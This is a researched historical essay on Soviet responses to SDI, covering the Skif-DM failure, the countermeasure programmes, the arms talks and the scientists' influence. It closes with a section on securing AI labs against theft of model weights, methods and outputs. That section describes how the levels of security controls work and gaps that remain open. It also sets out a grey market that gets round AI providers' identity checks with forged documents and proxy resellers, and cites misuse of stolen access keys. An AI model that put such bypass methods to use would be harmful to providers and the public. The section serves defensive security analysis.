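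The July 1985 decision moved the first launch forward to 1986, too early for even this laser to be ready, so the engineers designed a simpler spacecraft, Skif-DM. It began as little more than a mock-up, but the engineers gradually added a radar, a low-power laser for tracking, and balloon targets. They also added vents to test how a laser could expel its exhaust gas without pushing the spacecraft off aim. A real laser of this type would release carbon dioxide, which American analysts might recognise as laser exhaust, so the engineers planned to vent xenon and krypton instead and pass the test off as a geophysics experiment. The finished spacecraft was 40 metres long and weighed about 95 tonnes.

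Changes to the launch pad helped delay the flight until 1987. By then Gorbachev had demanded at the Reykjavik summit that the United States keep its space weapons in the laboratory, so a Soviet weapons test in orbit would have been embarrassing. Officials cancelled the target-tracking and gas-venting experiments in January 1987, according to the Smithsonian, or in February, according to Podvig. The Politburo, the Party's highest decision-making committee, allowed the launch only at the last moment.

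Energia lifted off on 15 May 1987 and performed well. After separating from the rocket, Skif-DM had to turn half a circle before firing its own engines to reach orbit. A software error kept it turning for two full revolutions. It stopped with its nose towards the Earth, fired its engines and burned up over the Pacific. Podvig suspects that the failure saved Moscow from a diplomatic setback.

By September all work on the next Skif had stopped. Officials withdrew money and support without formally cancelling it, which was normal Soviet practice. Podvig found no evidence that the other beam-weapon projects in SK-1000 continued after 1987.

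D-20 slowed down in the same year, but for more ordinary reasons. The military had asked for performance that the designers could not achieve. The Soviet Union and the United States were also close to agreeing to eliminate the Pershing II, and A-135 had been designed partly to stop up to 35 of those missiles. Work on A-135 continued because the ABM Treaty allowed a defence of Moscow, and the military accepted the system for experimental service in December 1989.

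### The turn after Reykjavik

Before Reykjavik, Soviet officials still wanted to match SDI as well as counter it. In the briefing papers that Holloway published, they argued for keeping the ABM Treaty in force for at least ten more years to delay the American shield, develop countermeasures, and "gain time to conduct analogous work in our own country". They expected to have only a demonstration model with space-based interceptors by 1995 and to begin flight tests of lasers by 2000.

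After the summit, Gorbachev and his chief arms negotiator said publicly that they had not asked Reagan to give up SDI. According to the *Paper Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency*, they said they had only wanted to limit it to research for ten years. They did not disclose that they had planned to use those years to catch up.

The Politburo met on 14 October 1986, two days after Reykjavik, and asked the Ministry of Defence what forces the country would need if the two sides agreed on reductions. It also asked the military and the defence industry to speed up work on countermeasures, especially against the space-based part of an American shield. According to the working notes of the Politburo (1986), Gorbachev told his colleagues that the Americans were wrong to think they could exhaust the Soviet Union economically or gain superiority through SDI. He wanted military spending left alone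 and "special attention" given to a possible response.

The Defence Council, a senior body for military policy, received the results in July 1987, and the leadership approved them soon afterwards. There were again two programmes under two ministries.

Protivodeystviye ("counteraction") belonged to the Ministry of General Machine Building. It grew out of SP-2000, an earlier plan to modernise Soviet missiles, submarines and bombers. It concentrated on getting missiles through a shield, with measures such as faster boosters and better decoys, but also addressed the danger that American missiles would destroy Soviet ones on the ground. Planners considered moving SS-24 missiles among many shelters so that an attacker would not know which shelters to hit. They also considered building silos for small missiles half a kilometre to a kilometre apart, instead of the usual six to ten kilometres.

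The Ministry of Radio Industry's Kontseptsiya-R ("Concept R") was mainly about attacking satellites. It included Kontakt and IS-MU, an upgrade of the existing Soviet anti-satellite system. A new project, Amulet, was meant to let Moscow's missile defences hit satellites in low orbit.

These programmes also included relabelled projects. Kontakt and IS-MU had been in development since at least 1984, and the ministry added early-warning satellites to Kontseptsiya-R, although they were not weapons. In February 1987, SP-2000 was expanded to include Albatros, an intercontinental missile that would carry a gliding warhead. Its designers presented it as a way to defeat American missile defences, but Podvig points out that their bureau was the only missile design bureau without an intercontinental missile in development at the time.

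The countermeasures were cheaper mainly because most of them used proven technology. Engineers could also fit many of them to missiles that the Soviet Union already had or was going to build anyway. Naryad-V, for instance, would have used the SS-19, which was already in service. The missile work in SP-2000 also had a loose schedule, with draft designs due in 1988 or 1989 and no dates for flight tests.

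The cost is much less certain. In an essay for the thirtieth anniversary of Reagan's speech, Podvig (2013) writes that countermeasures would have cost at most 5 per cent as much as the Soviet version of SDI. In his longer study, the 5 per cent estimate compares only Kontseptsiya-R with D-20. He gives no comparable figure for changing the missiles, and he warns that all Soviet military cost data are very unreliable. The argument from proven technology is therefore stronger than the argument from this percentage.

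The Soviet Union never carried out the missile and basing plans in Protivodeystviye. Planners meant to use them only if the talks on reducing long-range weapons failed or the United States left the ABM Treaty. A memorandum of January 1987 in Kataev's papers describes four possible futures. In the most worrying, both countries cut their long-range forces by half and then the United States withdraws from every treaty, leaving the Soviet Union with half as many missiles to get through an American shield. A credible plan for that case made agreeing to the cuts less risky. The Soviet Union also lost little by waiting, because the next generation of missiles was still years away.

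### How arms reductions came loose from SDI

At Reykjavik, Gorbachev had offered cuts in long-range and intermediate-range missiles only as part of a package that included limits on SDI. On 14 October the Politburo agreed to keep the package together. One senior member, Yegor Ligachev, said he had considered a separate deal on intermediate-range missiles but decided against it.

Ligachev raised the idea again on 26 February 1987, and this time he won. The Politburo notes *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments* (1987) record that Gorbachev supported the proposal early on, then objected that the SS-20, the main Soviet intermediate-range missile, was needed "to delay the deployment of SDI". When he summed up the meeting, he came down in favour, saying "let's untie the package".

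Gorbachev said the negotiations in Geneva were making no progress. The Soviet Union had also just ended its moratorium on nuclear tests, and he wanted a dramatic offer to repair the damage to public opinion. These reasons had little to do with countermeasures. Nobody in the notes mentions faster boosters or anti-satellite weapons, and the Defence Council would not see the new programmes for another five months.

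This fits poorly with Podvig's argument that confidence in countermeasures allowed Moscow to stop tying arms reductions to SDI. The notes contain no evidence that those present had countermeasures in mind, though some may have, since the January memorandum had already described many of them. The decision also makes sense without such confidence. Most of the United States was beyond the SS-20's range, so giving up the missile did not weaken the force that would have to get through an American shield.

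Moscow was giving up a possible countermeasure to SDI. The cheapest option that the CIA priced in 1987 was to convert 200 SS-20s into anti-satellite weapons, and the agency noted that the Soviet Union was offering to destroy those same missiles. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished that whole class of missiles, in Washington on 8 December 1987 (State Department, *Milestones*).

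Podvig's explanation works better for long-range missiles, which would have had to penetrate the shield. At the Washington summit the Soviet side effectively stopped making cuts to these missiles conditional on limits to SDI. The leadership had approved both countermeasure programmes by then, so the timing fits. The change was not obvious from outside, since only a month before the summit the CIA had predicted that Moscow would keep demanding constraints on SDI in return for such cuts. Negotiators went on discussing missile defence, but it did not become a major issue in START, the treaty on long-range weapons that followed.

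### What survived

Money and political support became scarcer at the end of the 1980s, and the most exotic projects disappeared first. Three projects had reached flight tests by 1990: IS-MU, Naryad-V and the Albatros glide vehicle. They came from three different programmes, including the supposedly symmetric SK-1000, and none was a beam weapon.

IS-MU survived several attempts to cancel it. In 1989 and 1990, the Foreign Ministry wanted to end the project to strengthen the Soviet position in negotiations. The industry replied that the country needed it either to destroy American missile-defence satellites or to use as a bargaining chip. IS-MU entered service in April 1991 and remained in service until August 1993.

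Officials at one point discussed deploying as many as a hundred Naryad-V interceptors. The designers tested one on a suborbital flight in November 1990 and apparently never tested the system as a weapon again. Its final rocket stage was later used to launch spacecraft.

The leadership cancelled the Albatros missile in September 1989 but kept its glide vehicle, which flew twice in 1990. Russia tested the vehicle again in February 2004 and presented it as an answer to a new generation of American missile defences. Podvig traces its successors up to Project 4202, which Russia then expected to be ready for deployment after 2018.

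Two design bureaus began work on a new solid-fuelled missile called Universal in place of the Albatros. After the Soviet Union broke up, the Moscow Institute of Thermal Technology finished it as the Topol-M. Russia put the first two in silos in 1997 and fielded the first mobile regiment in 2006. SDI had given the designers a new argument for building long-range missiles, although some American officials had hoped it would persuade Moscow that they were a poor investment.

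### Did SDI bankrupt the Soviet Union?

The idea that Star Wars won the Cold War is popular in both the United States and Russia. *The Strategic Defense Initiative and the End of the Cold War* (Lazzari 2008), a master's thesis by a US naval officer, quotes the Russian specialist Genrikh Trofimenko as saying that 99 per cent of Russians believed it. One version is that the cost of competing ruined the Soviet economy, and another is that fear of that cost forced Gorbachev to make concessions.

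The evidence that the cost of responding to SDI ruined the Soviet Union is poor. Podvig found that the expensive parts of the response, such as Energia, Buran and the Moscow missile defence, had started long before SDI. Most of the other projects stayed on paper, and those that didn't were among the cheapest. As of November 1987, the CIA had also seen no major new weapons purchases in response to SDI. It had heard of large increases in research, including a fivefold rise in funding for "space defense" in 1984, but research costs far less than buying weapons. The agency expected any big purchases to begin under the five-year plan for 1991 to 1995, but the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991.

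The CIA also estimated how much Moscow could afford to spend on answering SDI in the 1990s. It assumed that the economy would grow by 2.5 per cent a year and that the military would keep its 15 per cent share of national output. If other military spending did not grow, about 185 billion roubles would be available over the decade. If it grew by 2 per cent a year, only 40 billion would be left, and if it grew by more than 2.5 per cent, nothing would be left.

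The agency thought a limited response would cost less than 35 billion roubles, including 200 extra SS-24-class missiles, more bombers, 200 anti-satellite weapons and 30 space mines. A response based on advanced technology could have cost well over 100 billion. The Soviet Union could probably have afforded to counter SDI, but would have struggled to match it without cutting other weapons or taking a larger share of the economy. These were forecasts, and rather generous given how the Soviet economy actually performed, so they aren't evidence that SDI had already done any damage.

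Podvig judges the size of the Soviet effort mainly by flight tests and finished hardware, because the rouble figures are so unreliable. This evidence could miss the cost of an old, expensive project that escaped cuts because it was labelled a response to SDI. In that case, the American programme would have cost the Soviet economy money without starting anything new. Buran is an obvious candidate, but nobody has shown that the leadership would otherwise have cancelled it.

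### Did it force concessions?

The case for pressure is stronger, because Gorbachev plainly worried about the economy. Before Reykjavik he told the Politburo that the arms race was "already at the limit of our possibilities". After it, he said that an agreement would have helped economic development, and called this "the main thing". These remarks are hard to reconcile with Podvig's claim in his 2013 essay that cost ranked very low among the leaders' concerns at the time. His longer study claims more narrowly that moving resources from the military to civilians became prominent in internal discussions only around 1988, which may well be right. Gorbachev was also talking about the arms race as a whole, not just SDI.

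American officials thought they had leverage. A paper in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*, names stopping SDI as one of Gorbachev's two main aims in arms control. Moscow also made large concessions. A summary of Soviet and American records at the History News Network lists its decisions to untie the package and later to give up the SS-23, a missile it had only just deployed. The National Security Archive (2019), a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, adds that most of the boldest proposals in 1987, for deeper cuts and more intrusive inspections, came from the Soviet side.

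However, Gorbachev made these concessions after he had stopped demanding anything on SDI in return, and he got no limits on the programme. He may have given up hope of stopping SDI and wanted whatever relief he could get, or he may have decided that SDI was no longer worth stopping. The countermeasure programmes make the second explanation more plausible for the concessions on long-range missiles. For the INF Treaty, the Politburo notes suggest that the motives were public opinion and a wish to reduce confrontation.

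Podvig goes further and argues that SDI delayed disarmament. The Soviet Union agreed in November 1984 to resume arms talks, before its planners had seriously assessed SDI, and its positions were much the same as in 1983. SDI then prevented a deal at Reykjavik, and the Soviet defence industry used SDI to argue against any reductions.

Lazzari thinks that Gorbachev would probably have tried to end the Cold War even without SDI, but that SDI gave him another strong reason to negotiate. Svetlana Savranskaya and Thomas Blanton put more weight on the talks themselves, arguing in the National Security Archive's *The Last Superpower Summits* (2017) that the meetings between 1985 and 1991 greatly reduced each side's sense of threat.

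Kataev's papers cannot settle this dispute. He worked in the Party office that supervised the arms industry, so his files are very good evidence of which weapons the leadership approved and which it allowed to lapse, but weaker evidence of what Gorbachev feared. Podvig also used memoirs and interviews, but his finding of no sign that SDI changed the leaders' minds still relies heavily on what one official happened to keep. Lazzari's modest claim is compatible with both the papers and the Politburo notes. The claim that SDI bankrupted the Soviet Union is incompatible with them because the spending it requires never took place.

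## How much did the scientists matter?

The countermeasures that Soviet leaders approved in 1987 were much like those prominent Soviet scientists had been recommending since 1983. Some of the scientists, and the Americans who worked with them, believe the scientists' advice helped bring about the change. The dates fit this view, but the scientists were giving much the same advice in 1985, when the leaders did not follow it.

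### Three advisers

Evgeny Velikhov, a plasma physicist, directed the Soviet fusion programme and was a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. His colleague Roald Sagdeev recalls in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* (2025) that Velikhov ran a division of several hundred people at the Kurchatov Institute of Atomic Energy by about age 30. His work on powerful lasers brought him into contact with the arms industry. Yuri Andropov, who led the Soviet Union from 1982 to 1984, involved him in working groups of the Party leadership, and Velikhov later had a personal relationship with Gorbachev.

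Sagdeev, also a plasma physicist, directed the Academy's Institute of Space Research and went to the 1985 Geneva summit as an expert with the Soviet delegation. Andrei Kokoshin came from the policy side, as head of the political-military department at the Institute of USA and Canadian Studies, whose director, Georgy Arbatov, was the Kremlin's chief adviser on the United States. In Russian Peace and Democracy's *von Hippel, Frank and Sakharov, Andrei*, the American physicist Frank von Hippel, who often worked with the group, describes one member as a "minder" for politically naive scientists, and says this man "really got into it" and later became deputy defence minister. He almost certainly meant Kokoshin, who held that post in the 1990s.

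Velikhov's access to Gorbachev could also do harm. In the autumn of 1987, the director of a geochemistry institute told Velikhov that a vessel carrying nuclear warheads would leave a trail of radioactive argon that instruments could detect from miles away. Sagdeev wanted to calculate whether the signal would stand out from the background. Velikhov agreed, but admitted that he had already told Gorbachev. Several scientists wrote to Gorbachev that the method could not work, but according to Sagdeev the bureaucracy kept the letter from him. Gorbachev announced the supposed breakthrough to the world.

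### A secret commission and a public committee

Velikhov led two studies of SDI. Shortly after Reagan's speech, the Military Industrial Commission asked him to chair a closed group of scientists, officers and defence industry officials. This group thought even prototype beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000.

The public study came from the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace and Against the Nuclear Threat, which Velikhov and his colleagues founded at a conference in Moscow in May 1983. Velikhov was chairman, and Sagdeev and Kokoshin were his deputies. In *Interview with Roald Sagdeev* (1987), from War and Peace in the Nuclear Age, Sagdeev says that he and several colleagues had been in Washington discussing space weapons with American scientists, none of whom expected Reagan's announcement. They read about it in the newspapers on the flight home, decided to prepare an assessment,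 and had a first draft by the summer. The committee published a report in 1984 and a book, *Weaponry in Space*, in 1986.

Podvig is almost certain that the secret and public groups reached very similar conclusions. However, the public group could not discuss Soviet weapons. Von Hippel pointed out in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S.–Soviet Forum on Nuclear Winter* (1984) that the group's members calculated from basic physics and took their weapon descriptions from Western journals such as *Aviation Week*, which had no Soviet equivalent. He worried that discussing mostly American weapons supported the Soviet claim that Moscow only reacted to Washington. Even so, the book was unusually open by Soviet standards, and angry citizens wrote letters demanding that the government prosecute the committee for revealing how the country would defeat SDI.

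Soviet scientists could respond quickly partly because they had argued about missile defence before. Velikhov wrote in *Science and Scientists for a Nuclear-Weapon-Free World* (1989) that two earlier debates had "vaccinated" them. In the late 1960s, some physicists proposed using lasers and particle beams against missiles, and Lev Artsimovich, then head of the fusion programme, led the opposition. Around 1980, the rocket designer Vladimir Chalomey took a plan for orbiting interceptors directly to Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, but a commission under a deputy defence minister rejected it.

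Velikhov says a critical report by scientists persuaded the government to stop early work on beam weapons around 1972. But Podvig found that the Soviet Union ran Terra-3, an extensive programme of lasers for missile defence, until 1978, and ended it because the lasers did not perform well enough. The two men may be describing different projects. If not, failed experiments probably mattered more than Velikhov suggests.

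### The committee's argument

The committee gave the Federation of American Scientists an English summary of its November 1983 report. The committee assumed a 5-megawatt laser with a mirror 4 metres across, which seemed achievable within eight to ten years. It estimated that about 18 orbiting stations could destroy only 15 missiles in a massed launch, or up to 100 if the launches were spread over time. If Soviet engineers hardened the missiles to withstand 10 to 20 kilojoules per square centimetre, the system would destroy none.

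Next they asked what it would take to destroy 1,000 missiles in 100 seconds. The laser would need 60 megawatts of power and a 15-metre mirror, and its fuel would weigh 700 to 800 tonnes instead of 45. A beam's intensity on a distant target is proportional to the laser's power and to the square of the mirror's diameter, because a wider mirror spreads the beam less. Twelve times the power and 3.75 times the diameter make the beam about 170 times as intense. The United States would also need a launcher considerably larger than the Space Shuttle to put such a system in orbit.

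These figures assumed perfect reliability. The authors thought a real system would need spare stations and several layers of defence, with at least 50 platforms in orbit and a cost of roughly $400 billion for a single layer. They thought effective countermeasures would cost 1 to 2 per cent as much as the shield, and that this ratio would hold as the shield grew. The summary does not show how they arrived at these two estimates, so the estimates are much less persuasive than the laser calculations.

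Because countermeasures could defeat the SDI shield so easily, the scientists thought it would make sense mainly for a country that struck first and destroyed both its opponent's missiles and its opponent's means of attacking the shield. They therefore concluded that SDI would leave both countries dependent on the threat of retaliation while encouraging dangerous illusions about surviving a nuclear war. They also expected it to obstruct arms talks, because negotiators would no longer know how to compare the two sides' forces.

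Sagdeev also argued against building a matching Soviet shield because two shields in orbit would threaten each other. He estimated that each could destroy the other with less than 1 per cent of its firepower. There would be far fewer satellites than missiles, and the satellites' mirrors and sensors would be hard to protect. Each government would therefore have a strong reason to fire first in a crisis. He says the group advised the Soviet government not to develop a similar system and to prepare countermeasures in case it needed them.

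But the committee also gave Soviet leaders a reason to be more afraid. Westwick quotes a 1983 draft in which it warned that a space-based system could serve "as a direct weapon of attack". In its 1984 report, the committee devoted a chapter to strikes on ground targets and described beam weapons as especially effective for blinding command centres in a first strike. This does not strictly contradict its scepticism, since a laser far too weak to stop a thousand missiles in 100 seconds might still damage a few command posts at a moment of the attacker's choosing. Still, a nervous reader could easily have remembered the warnings about attack better than the scepticism about missile defence.

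By December 1987 Sagdeev himself was playing down the danger. He told an interviewer that striking the ground from space was technically possible but not very efficient, and would put the shield at risk. In his 1994 memoir he wrote, "If Americans oversold SDI, we Russians overbought it," and his own committee had contributed to that.

### Contacts with American physicists

Soviet and American scientists had been meeting to discuss nuclear weapons since 1957. Von Hippel's *Arms Control Physics* (1989) describes how American scientists argued in 1964 that missile defences would fail against a determined opponent and provoke an arms race. Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy, helped to persuade their government, which signed the ABM Treaty in 1972. Velikhov later took over both men's posts. He told von Hippel that he wanted his committee to restart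 the discussion with the roles reversed, so that Soviet scientists would make the case against defences to Washington through American scientists.

These contacts had some practical results. In early 1983 Velikhov discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons with Richard Garwin and other Americans. According to von Hippel, such discussions helped persuade the Soviet government to suspend its own anti-satellite tests that August. The draft treaty it then took to the United Nations drew substantially on a model by Garwin and the physicist Kurt Gottfried. Podvig agrees that scientists' efforts contributed, but adds that Moscow had already been seeking a ban on space weapons. The moratorium also left the industry free to develop new weapons such as Kontakt.

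The scientists' clearest success concerned nuclear testing. Gorbachev had suspended Soviet underground tests in August 1985, and American officials questioned whether anyone could verify a ban. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, offered to install earthquake sensors near both countries' test sites. The Soviet Foreign Ministry found the proposal unacceptable, so the group approached the Academy. Velikhov agreed to hold a workshop in May 1986, and by July American seismologists were recording data in Kazakhstan, about 100 kilometres from the Soviet test site.

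Velikhov also took Americans to places that the US government considered suspicious. In July 1989 he brought three congressmen, two reporters and several scientists to Sary Shagan, a test centre in Kazakhstan where the Pentagon said there were lasers that could attack satellites. The visitors had expected a laser of around 2 megawatts, but they found one of 20 kilowatts and a set of ruby lasers averaging about 100 watts in total. Von Hippel calculated that the larger laser's beam would be much weaker than sunlight by the time it reached a satellite. The group saw only part of the centre, and CIA analysts told them afterwards that there might be another laser facility there.

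It is less clear that Soviet scientists affected the American debate about SDI. Velikhov wrote that opponents of the programme cited his committee's work in Congress, and he was sure that the decision to respond asymmetrically had helped Congress limit SDI's budget. Von Hippel called the committee's direct effect on the debate "negligible". Lambeth and Lewis, whose RAND colleagues visited Sagdeev's institute in November 1986, took the intensity of the Soviet campaign as strong evidence that Moscow feared SDI would work. This was almost the opposite of the conclusion the scientists wanted.

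### Sakharov's intervention

Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, was not part of Velikhov's committee. The government sent him into internal exile in early 1980. According to Physics Today, he went on hunger strike several times, and officials repeatedly force-fed him. Gorbachev allowed him to return to Moscow in December 1986.

Two months later Sakharov spoke at an international disarmament forum that Velikhov had organised in Moscow. With Gorbachev present, he argued that the Soviet Union should stop demanding limits on SDI as a condition for cutting long-range weapons. He expected SDI to fail on its own. On 26 February the Politburo agreed to negotiate separately on intermediate-range missiles. Some historians attribute this decision to Sakharov's speech.

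Westwick calls that story mythology. Sakharov had been out of weapons work since 1968 and back in Moscow for only weeks. Soviet opposition to SDI and the ministries' interest in space weapons both continued after the speech. The Politburo notes are also evidence against the story, because Ligachev considered a separate deal in October 1986, while Sakharov was still in exile.

The February decision also did not do what Sakharov asked, which was to free the talks on long-range weapons. Podvig thinks Moscow effectively dropped the condition at the Washington summit in December 1987. Westwick puts the decisive retreat in 1989, when Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze acted without the approval of the agencies that usually settled arms control policy. Sakharov may have made either step easier to defend in public, but he did not bring about a sudden reversal.

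### Did the advice change policy?

Some scholars give scientists a large role. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista attributes part of the change in Soviet policy to a transnational movement in which scientists were prominent. Scientists could plausibly have had this influence because power in the Soviet Union was so concentrated that an adviser who could reach the leader did not need to win over a parliament or the public. Velikhov had that access, and in the seismic project he got round a ministry's refusal.

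The July 1985 decision is a serious problem for any strong version of this argument. The leadership had received Velikhov's secret assessment and could read the public one, but approved the matching programmes anyway. Gorbachev had been in office only four months, so perhaps the scientists needed more time with him. But according to Podvig, the internal reports also recommended further research on beam weapons, which may have helped the industry justify its plans. The scientists had technical reasons for wanting this research. Sagdeev later called the technology for attacking a shield a "Siamese twin" of the technology for building one.

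The scientists were also competing with people who had more power over weapons. An academic could tell Gorbachev that these people were wrong, but they wrote the plans and ran the factories. The Energia design bureau had drawn up plans for battle stations in orbit, including one to strike targets on the ground. A Soviet laser scientist told Westwick that the "hotheads" who believed in such weapons were often at TsNIIMash, the central analysis institute of the Ministry of General Machine Building. Another believer, General Nikolai Chervov, headed the General Staff department that helped prepare arms control documents.

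The scientists seem to have affected what the government said before they affected what it built. In December 1985 Velikhov appeared at a Moscow press conference with Sagdeev, Arbatov and a general. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Promise Stiff Response to ‘Star Wars’* reports that when asked whether the Soviet Union would try to match SDI, he replied, "We are not getting involved in any adventures" of that kind. He also said that Soviet scientists were developing responses twice as cost-effective as SDI. That was a much weaker claim than his committee's estimate that countermeasures would cost 1 to 2 per cent as much as SDI, making them 50 to 100 times cheaper.

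His answer about matching SDI was misleading, because the leadership had approved D-20 and SK-1000 five months earlier. Velikhov may not have known how large the programmes were. Gorbachev's letter to Reagan of 24 December, in which he threatened to develop Soviet space weapons, was closer to actual policy. Von Hippel writes that the committee helped persuade Gorbachev to announce an asymmetric response, and he may well be right. It is harder to show that the committee changed the weapons programmes.

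The resemblance between the committee's countermeasures and the programmes of 1987 is weak evidence that the scientists influenced those programmes. The ideas were familiar by then, and some of the projects were older than the programmes. The military had also done its own studies of SDI, so the leaders would have received technical advice even without the committee.

Most of those who have described these events also had reasons to favour one version. Velikhov wrote his 1989 article for the Foreign Ministry's journal, though he claimed only that scientists had influenced the leadership "to some extent". Von Hippel was a friend and collaborator. Former Soviet officials usually insist that they understood SDI's limits very early and that it never changed their policies. If so, the scientists had little to teach them, but it is then hard to explain why the officials approved so much in 1985.

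Kokoshin's later work suggests that he kept believing in asymmetry. In *Политико-военные и военно-стратегические проблемы национальной безопасности России и международной безопасности* (Kokoshin 2013), a book on Russian and international security, he argues that strategic balance does not require equal numbers of missiles and warheads, because nuclear weapons are so destructive that, up to a point, differences in arsenal size matter little. Three retired generals write in the foreword that he often returned to asymmetry as a way to make the best use of limited resources. By then he had been first deputy defence minister and secretary of the Security Council, so the idea had at least one powerful advocate after the Soviet Union ended. His later views are weak evidence about who persuaded Gorbachev in the 1980s.

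Podvig attributes the July 1985 decision to sceptical officials having no alternative plan, and this is also the best explanation for the delay between the scientists' advice and the policy. The scientists' findings did not provide an alternative until the Geneva summit that November revived the arms talks. Once deep cuts became a serious possibility, Gorbachev needed some assurance that a smaller Soviet force could still get through an American shield, which the scientists had been offering since 1983. The Foreign Ministry also set up a council of experts from the Academy, who could now challenge the military's technical claims inside the government.

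Scientists also helped find terms that both governments could discuss. At the February 1987 forum, a workshop considered setting numerical limits on equipment such as lasers, so that the two sides would no longer have to argue about where research ended under the ABM Treaty. The Soviet government and Paul Nitze both took up the idea, which a journalist traced to John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists. Velikhov's committee later studied cutting both countries' nuclear arsenals to 5 per cent of existing levels, and found that the balance could be stable provided both relied on single-warhead missiles such as the Topol.

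## What does hardening an AI lab protect, and what does it leave open?

Soviet scientists studied SDI by asking which attacks an American shield could stop and which would get past it. The same question is useful for a frontier lab, but a lab has several things worth stealing, and a measure that protects one may do nothing to protect another.

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a RAND report, that model weights are the most immediately useful asset to steal, because a thief needs no further research to exploit them. The report mainly covers the methods and design know-how that labs use to improve their models. A rival who steals these still needs chips, data and engineers to use them, but can then apply them to one model after another.

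According to research the report cites, improvements in such methods halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival whose methods were two years behind the leader's would need eight times as much computing power to get the same result. Stealing the leader's methods would save the rival less than that, because researchers published many of the improvements.

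| What a rival might want | What the rival would gain | Main protection | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A working copy of the model | Isolated servers, limits on outgoing data, few people with access | Insiders with access, compromised hardware or suppliers |
| Training methods and code | The means to build better models of its own | Separate compartments for each project, restricted devices and networks | Ideas short enough to pass on in conversation |
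| Model outputs | Answers, and material for training another model | Customer verification, monitoring, restricted release | Whatever an accepted customer receives |
| Staff knowledge | Methods, and a sense of what works | Vetting, need-to-know rules, exit procedures | What people remember after they leave |
| Computing hardware | The power to train and run models | Guarded buildings, tamper protection, supply-chain checks | Chips that the rival buys or rents elsewhere |

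A lab's own security matters least for hardware. Few rivals would try to steal hardware from a data centre when they could look for chips elsewhere, and only governments and suppliers can do much to stop them getting chips that way.

### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for lab security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues wrote for RAND. They identified 38 distinct ways to attack a lab's weights, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Each level describes the attackers that a lab could probably stop:

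| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or are not targeting the lab in particular |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state hacking organisations, in the kind of operation they can run more than 100 times a year |
| 5 | The most capable states, in the handful of operations they care about most |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to methods and know-how, and found 44 ways they could leak. A lab can be at different levels for different assets. If it thought rivals were mainly after its weights, it might protect those to level 4 and its methods only to level 2.

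The findings rest partly on the judgement of 20 experts consulted at and around a workshop in May 2025. The experts thought that even the weakest class of attacker could plausibly get secrets by targeting people. This is opinion rather than a count of real incidents, but people are an obvious weak point because some of the most valuable ideas in AI are so compact that an outsider could pick them up from an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

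### How the measures work

The simplest way to protect model weights is to keep them in few places. To meet level 2 in the 2024 report, a lab must store them only on servers, not laptops, which rules out whole classes of attack on employees' devices. At levels 4 and 5, labs would also disconnect their most sensitive research systems from outside networks.

Labs can also limit how fast data leaves their servers, which protects a model's weights only because they are so large. Suppose the weights fill one terabyte and the lab caps outgoing traffic at one megabit per second. A thief would need about 93 days to copy them, which gives the lab time to notice. But a 50-kilobyte description of how the lab trained the model would leave in under half a second.

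Hardware protection becomes important at level 4, where Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise labs to stop trusting software and general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. Labs would have someone independent check their supply chain, fit server racks with tamper protection and replace equipment often. They would also shield rooms to block the radio signals through which computers leak information. Some experts with backgrounds in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that the physical measures were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence work considered them essential against states.

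Staff vetting starts at level 3, where a lab would screen new employees and monitor staff for unusual behaviour. At level 4 it would also restrict foreign travel and require staff to report relationships and take holidays, so that colleagues might notice anything odd in their absence. At level 5 people working on the most sensitive methods would need something like a government security clearance. They could not work from home and might have to live on site.

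Vetting will miss some people, so labs also divide their secrets into compartments. A foreign agent who got a job at a well-compartmented lab would learn about only one area. But this division hinders research, because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. Methods are also spread across people, documents and conversations, so protecting them disrupts daily work much more than locking up a file does. A lab that hardened itself enough to stop a determined state could slow its own progress, which would help its rivals even if they stole nothing.

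Customer verification is meant to control who receives a model's outputs. American AI services bar users in China through measures that include location blocks, phone verification and live biometric identity checks. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market that gets around these measures. Intermediaries forge identity documents and, if that fails, travel to low-income countries to recruit people who will pass the checks in person. Proxy services called transfer stations then resell the access and pass on customers' requests, hiding who sent them.

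An identity check also does not stop an attacker who steals an approved customer's credentials. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's access keys from its software suppliers. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

Monitoring can catch some of this, but many businesses do not want an AI company to keep their data. In September 2026, Anthropic introduced a system for these businesses that combines automated misuse checks with a promise to retain none of their data, according to *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026).

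### What labs have reached

Outsiders have little way of telling how secure the labs are. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that the labs' security levels are not public, and that researchers sometimes still keep model weights on their own laptops, although this will probably become rarer. A lab that allowed this would fail a level 2 requirement.

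Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are somewhat more optimistic. They think that most frontier labs may already have the measures for the two lowest levels, which are close to ordinary good practice, and that labs could start on level 3 now.

Anthropic, which has its own scale, wrote in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* that some future models might need the protections it calls ASL-3. It adopted them in May 2025 for its model Claude Opus 4, including a cap on outgoing traffic. They were meant to stop most attackers, including organised criminals, but not states that singled Anthropic out. The standard is closest to level 3 on RAND's scale.

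Level 5 still seems some way off. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), published in May, is a first attempt to turn it into detailed requirements. It covers only the measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and hardware procurement. It invites labs and government agencies to try the requirements and report back, and acknowledges that some of them differ greatly from current practice. It is therefore unlikely that any lab had reached level 5 by May 2026.

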